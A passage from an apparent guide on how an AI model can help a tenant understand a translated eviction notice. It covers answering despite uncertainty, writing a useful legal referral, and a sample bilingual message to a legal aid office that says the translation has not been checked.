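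Some people will still have nobody to ask. They may live far from an office, speak a language that no local interpreter knows, or fear that contacting an agency will lead to deportation. The assistant's doubt is a poor reason to withhold an answer from them, because they would then have to guess what the document says. The assistant can check its work more carefully and suggest whatever is safest if it turns out to be wrong. For the tenant, that means paying by the earliest plausible date if they can, leaving the plan unsigned, and keeping the notice and any receipts. The assistant should also offer a referral again when the next document arrives, since a court summons may give the tenant more time to find someone.

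### What a useful referral contains

If the assistant writes only "Consult a lawyer", the tenant still has to find out what kind of lawyer they need, whether they can afford one and how to explain an English document they can't read. A useful referral does most of this work for them. It includes the name of a suitable office and its current telephone number and opening hours, which the assistant should look up rather than recall. It also explains what to bring, what to ask and what to do if nobody answers.

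The assistant should refer the reader to someone who can resolve the particular doubt. A bilingual person can check whether the Spanish is accurate, but may know nothing about eviction. Staff at a court's self-help center can explain forms and procedures, but they don't advise either side on strategy. A legal aid lawyer, or a tenants' organization with lawyers on staff, can advise the reader on whether to sign the plan.

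As with the message to the landlord, the assistant can draft the first message to the office in English and Spanish:

> I speak Spanish and need an interpreter. On Friday I received a notice to pay $1,800 in rent or leave within three days. I believe the last day to pay is Wednesday. Is that right, and is the notice valid? Should I sign the payment plan it offers? I have attached a photo of the notice. An AI assistant translated it, and nobody has checked the translation.

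Someone at a busy office can see from this that the case is urgent and which language the tenant speaks. The last two sentences prompt them to read the English notice instead of trusting the summary. The tenant can also attach the assistant's citations so the reviewer can go straight to the doubtful lines.

Any mistake the assistant made will carry over into the tenant's message to the lawyer, but the lawyer can correct it. For example, a lawyer who reads "I believe the last day to pay is Wednesday" can tell the tenant that it is really Tuesday, provided that the tenant sends the message in time. The assistant should therefore put the referral near the top of its answer, beside the deadline, where a tenant who stops reading halfway will still see it.
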